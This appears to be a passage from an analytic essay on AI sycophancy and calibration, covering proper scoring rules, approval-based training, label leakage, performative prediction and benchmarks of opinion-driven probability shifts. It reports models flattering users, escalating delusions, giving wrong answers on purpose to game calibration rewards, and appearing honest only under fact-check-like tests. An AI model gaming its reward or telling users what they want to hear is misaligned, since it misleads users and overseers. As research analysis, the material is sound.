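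This is what the simulated loop would look like from outside, but we can't tell from the logs whether the loop caused the delusions. Everyone in the sample had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. To treat sycophancy as evidence of a cause, we would need to know how common it is in conversations with people who don't become deluded. If ordinary users receive just as much flattery, its likelihood ratio is one. Some of the 19 may also have already held their beliefs when they came to the chatbot, in which case its agreement would have changed little. Moore and colleagues describe their findings as correlations, and had few diagnoses or other health records to check them against. The labels are also imperfect, as the labelling model matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time.

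Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) tried to separate users' influence on the chatbot from its influence on them in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, a follow-up on logs from 19 users recruited through the same support group and media contacts. They fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message raises the chance of later ones by an amount that fades with time. The model fitted far better when the chatbot's messages could influence the user's than when they couldn't. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's weaker effect on users lasted longer.

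One event can precede another and help predict it without causing it. The chatbot and the user may both have been following the same topic, or the user's state of mind may have been changing for reasons not in the log. With about 390,000 messages, even a small unmodelled dependence of this kind could produce a highly significant result. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that an experiment that tried to induce delusions would be unethical. Their labels are also based on what people wrote, which may differ from what they believed.

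The strongest pathway in their results runs from the chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones, and the simulation leaves it out. The simulated bot looks up new facts each round and has no memory. A real chatbot reads its previous replies and tends to stay consistent with them, so an early error can reappear in dozens of messages. A user who counts each repetition as new evidence makes the same mistake as a patient who treats two tests with shared errors as independent. In the opening example, if messages two to ten only repeated the first, the odds should have doubled only once, giving a belief of 0.18.

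Because GPT-4o features heavily in the logs, we can also infer less from them about later chatbots. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit that compared chatbots, reviewers described GPT-4o as claiming consciousness and escalating users' delusions. One reviewer found that GPT-5 consistently challenged false claims, but often after a short opening remark that seemed to validate them. *DelusionEval* (Moore, 2026) tested contemporary chatbots using transcripts from 18 users who reported delusional spirals, and found that the chatbots still show the behaviours characteristic of these spirals.

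## A language model as judge, scored against truth or against approval

A language model acting as judge states a probability, and a user or another model tries to change it. How well a proper scoring rule works depends on what the rule counts as the outcome. The examples so far have mostly assumed that somebody records whether the event happened. For a language model, the recorded outcome, or *label*, may instead be a rater's verdict, another model's assessment or a click on a thumbs-up button.

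Suppose a claim has a 0.3 probability of being true, but users approve of the answer "yes" with probability 0.7. If a model is scored against approval with the Brier rule, it minimizes its expected loss by reporting 0.7, because a proper rule elicits the probability of whatever label it is applied to. Measured against the truth, that report has an expected loss of 0.37, compared with 0.21 for a report of 0.3.

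When a model is scored against approval, a user can move its report just by stating an opinion. If users who have said they believe the claim approve of "yes" 90% of the time, and all others 20% of the time, the best report rises from 0.2 to 0.9 when a user professes belief. The opinion is excellent evidence about the approval label, even though it may be worthless as evidence about the claim. The model has correctly updated its prediction of approval instead of its prediction of the truth, and higher stakes would only make it do so more reliably.

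Mixing in some accurate labels helps only partly. Suppose fact-checkers supply 80% of the labels and users supply the rest. If the model's input doesn't show who will supply the label, its best report is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. If the input does show this, the model will report 0.3 to the fact-checkers and 0.7 to the users, and will look honest in any test that resembles a fact check.

### Which training methods reward approval

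When developers train chatbots on human preferences, they usually first fit a *reward model* to predict which of two responses a person will prefer, typically using the log score. A reward model that predicts accurately also learns the raters' taste for agreement. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) cites earlier findings that people and reward models both give higher ratings to responses that affirm the user.

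In the second stage, the chatbot learns to write responses that the reward model rates highly. This reward isn't a proper score, because the chatbot is rewarded for winning approval, not for predicting it. If "yes" wins approval 70% of the time and "no" 30%, the chatbot should always say "yes" to maximize its reward, just as Roth's gambler named candidate A at 51%. If a user asks for a probability, the chatbot should give whichever number users like best.

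Other kinds of training have different labels. A model's initial training scores its predictions of the next word in existing text, so the label is whatever the writer wrote, including any mistakes. In training on mathematics or factual questions with an answer key, the label is the answer in the key, whether or not it would please a user.

Approval also does not fully explain sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that four recent OpenAI and Anthropic models had answered correctly and asked them again with an added claim supporting a plausible wrong option. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when the claim came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. When the user and such a source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. The user still had some special influence,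 since an unsupported claim swayed the models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

In another test, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private factual grader would. Both versions said that the score depended only on correctness. The user's false claim shifted answers by about the same amount in each. If the models had been telling users what they wanted to hear while believing something else, the private grader should have reduced the shift. The result looks more like a judge giving the user's word too much weight. Approval training could still be the cause, because it could have created a habit of deferring to users that persists even when the user won't see the answer.

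### When someone can move the label

A persuader may be able to influence the label itself, for instance by persuading some of the people who grade the answers. If the persuader can change the probability of a positive label by at most ε, an honest report of the label's probability shifts by at most ε. Under the Brier score, this adds at most ε² to the expected loss measured against the original label.

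The judge's own report can also influence the label. An AI grader might read a forecast before deciding whether it came true, for example. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, calls this *leakage* and works out what it does to honest reporting. Take a label that is equally likely to be positive or negative, so that an honest report of 1/2 has an expected Brier score of −1/4. If reporting 1/2 + ε also raises the chance of a positive label to 1/2 + ε, the expected score becomes

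−(1/2 + ε)(1/2 − ε) = −1/4 + ε²,

a gain of exactly ε². With ε = 0.1, the judge reports 0.6 and gains 0.01.

The gain is this small only because the belief starts at one half, where an honest report gets the same Brier score for either label. If a judge's belief p is above one half and the judge can raise the label's probability to p + ε in the same way, the gain is ε(2p − 1) + ε². At ε = 0.05, this is 0.0025 for a belief of 0.5 and 0.0425 for a belief of 0.9. An honest judge's expected score is highest near certainty, so a judge with influence over the label has an incentive to make it more predictable.

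Della Penna also proves a general limit. If changing the label changes the payment for any given report by at most L, leakage of ε reduces the advantage of honesty by at most 2Lε. Half of this comes from the lie's effect on its own label. The other half comes from a grader who was already biased, so that the honest report would have scored badly anyway. For the Brier score, L is 1, so a misreport can pay only if its usual penalty is at most 2ε:

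shift ≤ √(2ε).

This is the bribe bound with 2ε in place of B/β. At ε = 0.02 it allows a shift of 0.20, although a judge whose belief is one half would not gain from a misreport larger than 0.04. The log score has no finite L, so the bound does not cover it unless the payer limits how extreme a report can be.

The stakes, β, don't appear in this formula. A payer can make a bribe less effective by raising β, but when the adviser can move the label, β multiplies both the gain from lying and the penalty. Della Penna concludes that higher stakes can outweigh an adviser's outside interests but can't solve the problem of a label that the adviser controls.

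One remedy is to settle a random share a of cases with an independent label, which reduces leakage to (1 − a)ε. With ε = 0.1, over 80% of cases need independent labels to guarantee that no misreport of 0.20 or more benefits the forecaster. The judge must also be unable to influence which cases are selected. Another remedy is to score each forecaster against a label built only from other people's reports. This removes the forecaster's own influence, but the best report is then a prediction of what the others will say, including any bias they share.

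### Predictions that change the event

Even a perfectly recorded outcome can depend on the report. A prediction of high inflation, for example, may lead people to buy goods early and so push prices up. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies a model in which a report of q changes the event's probability from p to αq + (1 − α)p. Under the Brier score, the best report when α is below one half is

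p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α),

or the nearest of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. With p = 0.7 and α = 1/4, the judge reports 0.80 and the event's probability rises to 0.725. The report exaggerates even the probability that it helped to create. Once α reaches one half, the best report is 0 or 1 for any p other than one half.

Chan considers fining forecasters who fail an audit, which they are more likely to do the further their report is from p. Adding the fine to a proper score reduces the exaggeration but never removes it, because the fine barely affects the smallest exaggerations. A flat fee combined with the fine makes honesty optimal. But the auditor would need some idea of the true probability, and Chan says it is unclear how anyone would impose such a fine on an algorithm.

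*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) shows how much harm this can do with the example of a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No prediction can be accurate, since a prediction above 70% leads to care that lowers the risk to 20%, and any other prediction leaves it at 90%. The best Brier score comes from predicting exactly 70%, so these patients don't get the extra care.

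The doctors could instead ask for two predictions, one with extra care and one without, but they can only score the prediction for the treatment they choose. An honest predictor expects a Brier loss of 0.16 if they give the care and 0.09 if they don't, because the 90% risk of death without care is closer to certainty than the 20% risk with it. The predictor therefore does better by claiming that the extra care is even deadlier than doing without it. If the doctors believe this, they withhold the care, and the false prediction is never scored.

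Hudson's solution is to use two predictors and give each one its own score minus the other's. Steering the doctors towards a more predictable treatment raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains from it. Suppose one predictor claims the risk with extra care is 95%. The other can say 20%, and if the doctors act on the more favourable prediction, the second predictor expects to win by (0.95 − 0.20)² = 0.56. Hudson proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium under this scoring, and that the doctors choose the best treatment in every equilibrium. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can achieve that result.

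The proof assumes that both predictors know the true probabilities. Hudson also trained small neural networks in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. Networks trained without competition learned to steer the decision, while competing networks became more accurate about all the actions and led to better decisions. Hudson deliberately let the training process reward influence over the decision. Training on historical data doesn't reward this, since a prediction can't change the past. Models might still learn to influence outcomes if they search for high-scoring predictions, or if developers repeatedly select the version that scores best after deployment.

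### Training on answers that can be checked

Scoring a model against an answer key keeps users' approval out of the label, but it doesn't stop the model from influencing its own label. The model usually gives an answer and then states the probability that the answer is correct, so it chooses the event it is predicting. Under a Brier score alone, it can give a wrong answer on purpose, report a probability of 0 and earn a perfect score.

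Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevent this by adding one point for a correct answer. An honest model whose answer has a chance p of being right then expects

p − p(1 − p) = p²,

which rises with p, so the model should give its best answer and report its true confidence. They call the method *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards*, or RLCR.

Doubling the weight on the Brier score changes the expected reward to 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below one half. The model can earn zero by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting a confidence of 0, so it should give up on hard questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) report this pattern in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, on questions about a set of short texts, some of which they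 had removed.

| Reward | Right answers, easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Some of the models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The doubled Brier reward did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. A model may not discover this strategy, but a well-chosen reward removes the incentive for it.

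Damani and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 similar questions, then tested it on these and on six other datasets.

| Training | Right answers, same kind of question | Calibration error | Right answers, other datasets | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

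RLCR made the model's confidence almost perfectly calibrated on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar ones it halved the untrained model's calibration error to 0.21, which is still large. The improvement doesn't always extend to other kinds of questions. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), training a similar model with a Brier reward cut its calibration error on trivia from 0.42 to 0.16, but on school mathematics problems the error was 0.32 before training and 0.33 after.

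### How far an opinion moves a model's probability

None of these tests included anyone trying to persuade the model. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measured how opinions affect the probabilities that models state. They asked models how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral and whether some behaviour was acceptable in a given country. Each question came with a piece of evidence and either no opinion, the opinion of a named third person or the same opinion from the user. The third person served as a control, because a model may reasonably treat anyone's opinion as evidence.

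The table gives the shifts in *log odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds, towards the outcome that the third person or user predicted. The first two columns of figures don't always add up to the third.

| Model | Effect of a third person's opinion | Further effect if it is the user's | Total | A belief of 0.5 would become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.08 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
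| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Phi-4 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

Attributing the opinion to the user had a statistically significant extra effect on every model. Without the control, GPT-4o mini would look more than twice as sycophantic as Claude Haiku 4.5, but most of its shift would have occurred no matter whose opinion it was. When Atwell and colleagues strengthened the user's wording from "believe" to "am pretty sure" in a small test on Llama-3.2-3B, the total shift doubled to 1.11.

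They also checked whether the models' probabilities were consistent with Bayes' rule. Each model stated its prior and how likely the evidence was if the outcome did or didn't happen, and the researchers calculated the posterior from these numbers. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the models' stated posteriors typically differed from the calculated ones by 0.20 to 0.45.

Adding the user's opinion often left this average error almost unchanged. It generally increased the error when the model had already overreacted to the evidence and reduced it when the model had underreacted. Atwell and colleagues describe the reductions as accidental, because the opinion pushes the model in the same direction whatever the evidence justifies. The average error can therefore change little even when individual reports shift a lot.

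The benchmark gives the user's opinion no weight as evidence, which is too strict if users know something the model doesn't. The comparison with a third person's opinion is fairer, but it still assumes that the user knows no more than a stranger.

Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B on the answers that best fitted Bayes' rule cut the extra effect of an opinion coming from the user, rather than a third person, from 1.16 to 0.12. Part of this drop came from the model giving more weight to a third person's opinion, whose effect rose from about zero to 0.66. The total effect of the user's opinion therefore fell only to 0.78.

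Shapira and colleagues found the opposite side effect when they tested how readily models accept good information. On questions where the added claim was correct half the time, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion in 21% of cases, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But it also adopted suggestions from apparently reliable sources in only 27% of cases, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Prompts designed to reduce sycophancy lowered both rates. A judge that rarely changes its answer is hard to fool, but it also misses evidence that would have improved its score.

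### Does calibration survive a persuader?

No published study appears to have trained a model with a proper scoring rule on ordinary questions and then measured its stated probabilities with a persuader present. The closest evidence on persuasive argument comes from the Old Bailey experiments by Wei and colleagues, but they did not train their judge this way within the experiment.

Two other studies approach the question indirectly. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) rewarded Qwen3-8B for agreeing with wrong answers planted in its prompts. The model's calibration got worse, but the change was not statistically significant. Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, included social pressure in training and rewarded models separately for resisting it and for using the evidence they were given. This reduced sycophancy by up to 17 percentage points under a form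 of pressure not used in training. The result suggests that resistance can generalize, but a lower rate of sycophantic answers doesn't show that the models' probabilities are accurate.

Calibration learned through training like RLCR may not carry over when a persuader supplies the evidence. Damani and colleagues trained their model on questions with missing and irrelevant paragraphs, which teaches it to be less confident when evidence is thin, but nobody had written or selected those paragraphs to mislead it. A model can be perfectly calibrated on such questions while treating every text as honest, and it would then be a naive judge if a persuader wrote the texts.

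A direct test could give models with and without this training the same questions, then add true and false claims from users and from other sources. Including true claims would keep a model that rarely changes its answers from looking well calibrated.

Adding persuaders to the training should help, because the best report would then have to take their messages into account. But the model would learn how far to trust the persuaders in its training, and others may be less reliable. If users' suggestions are right 70% of the time in training, the model learns to give a suggested answer a probability of 0.7. If a new persuader is right only 10% of the time and the model can't tell them apart from those users, reporting 0.7 adds 0.36 to the expected Brier loss. More training with the original users would only bring the report closer to 0.7.
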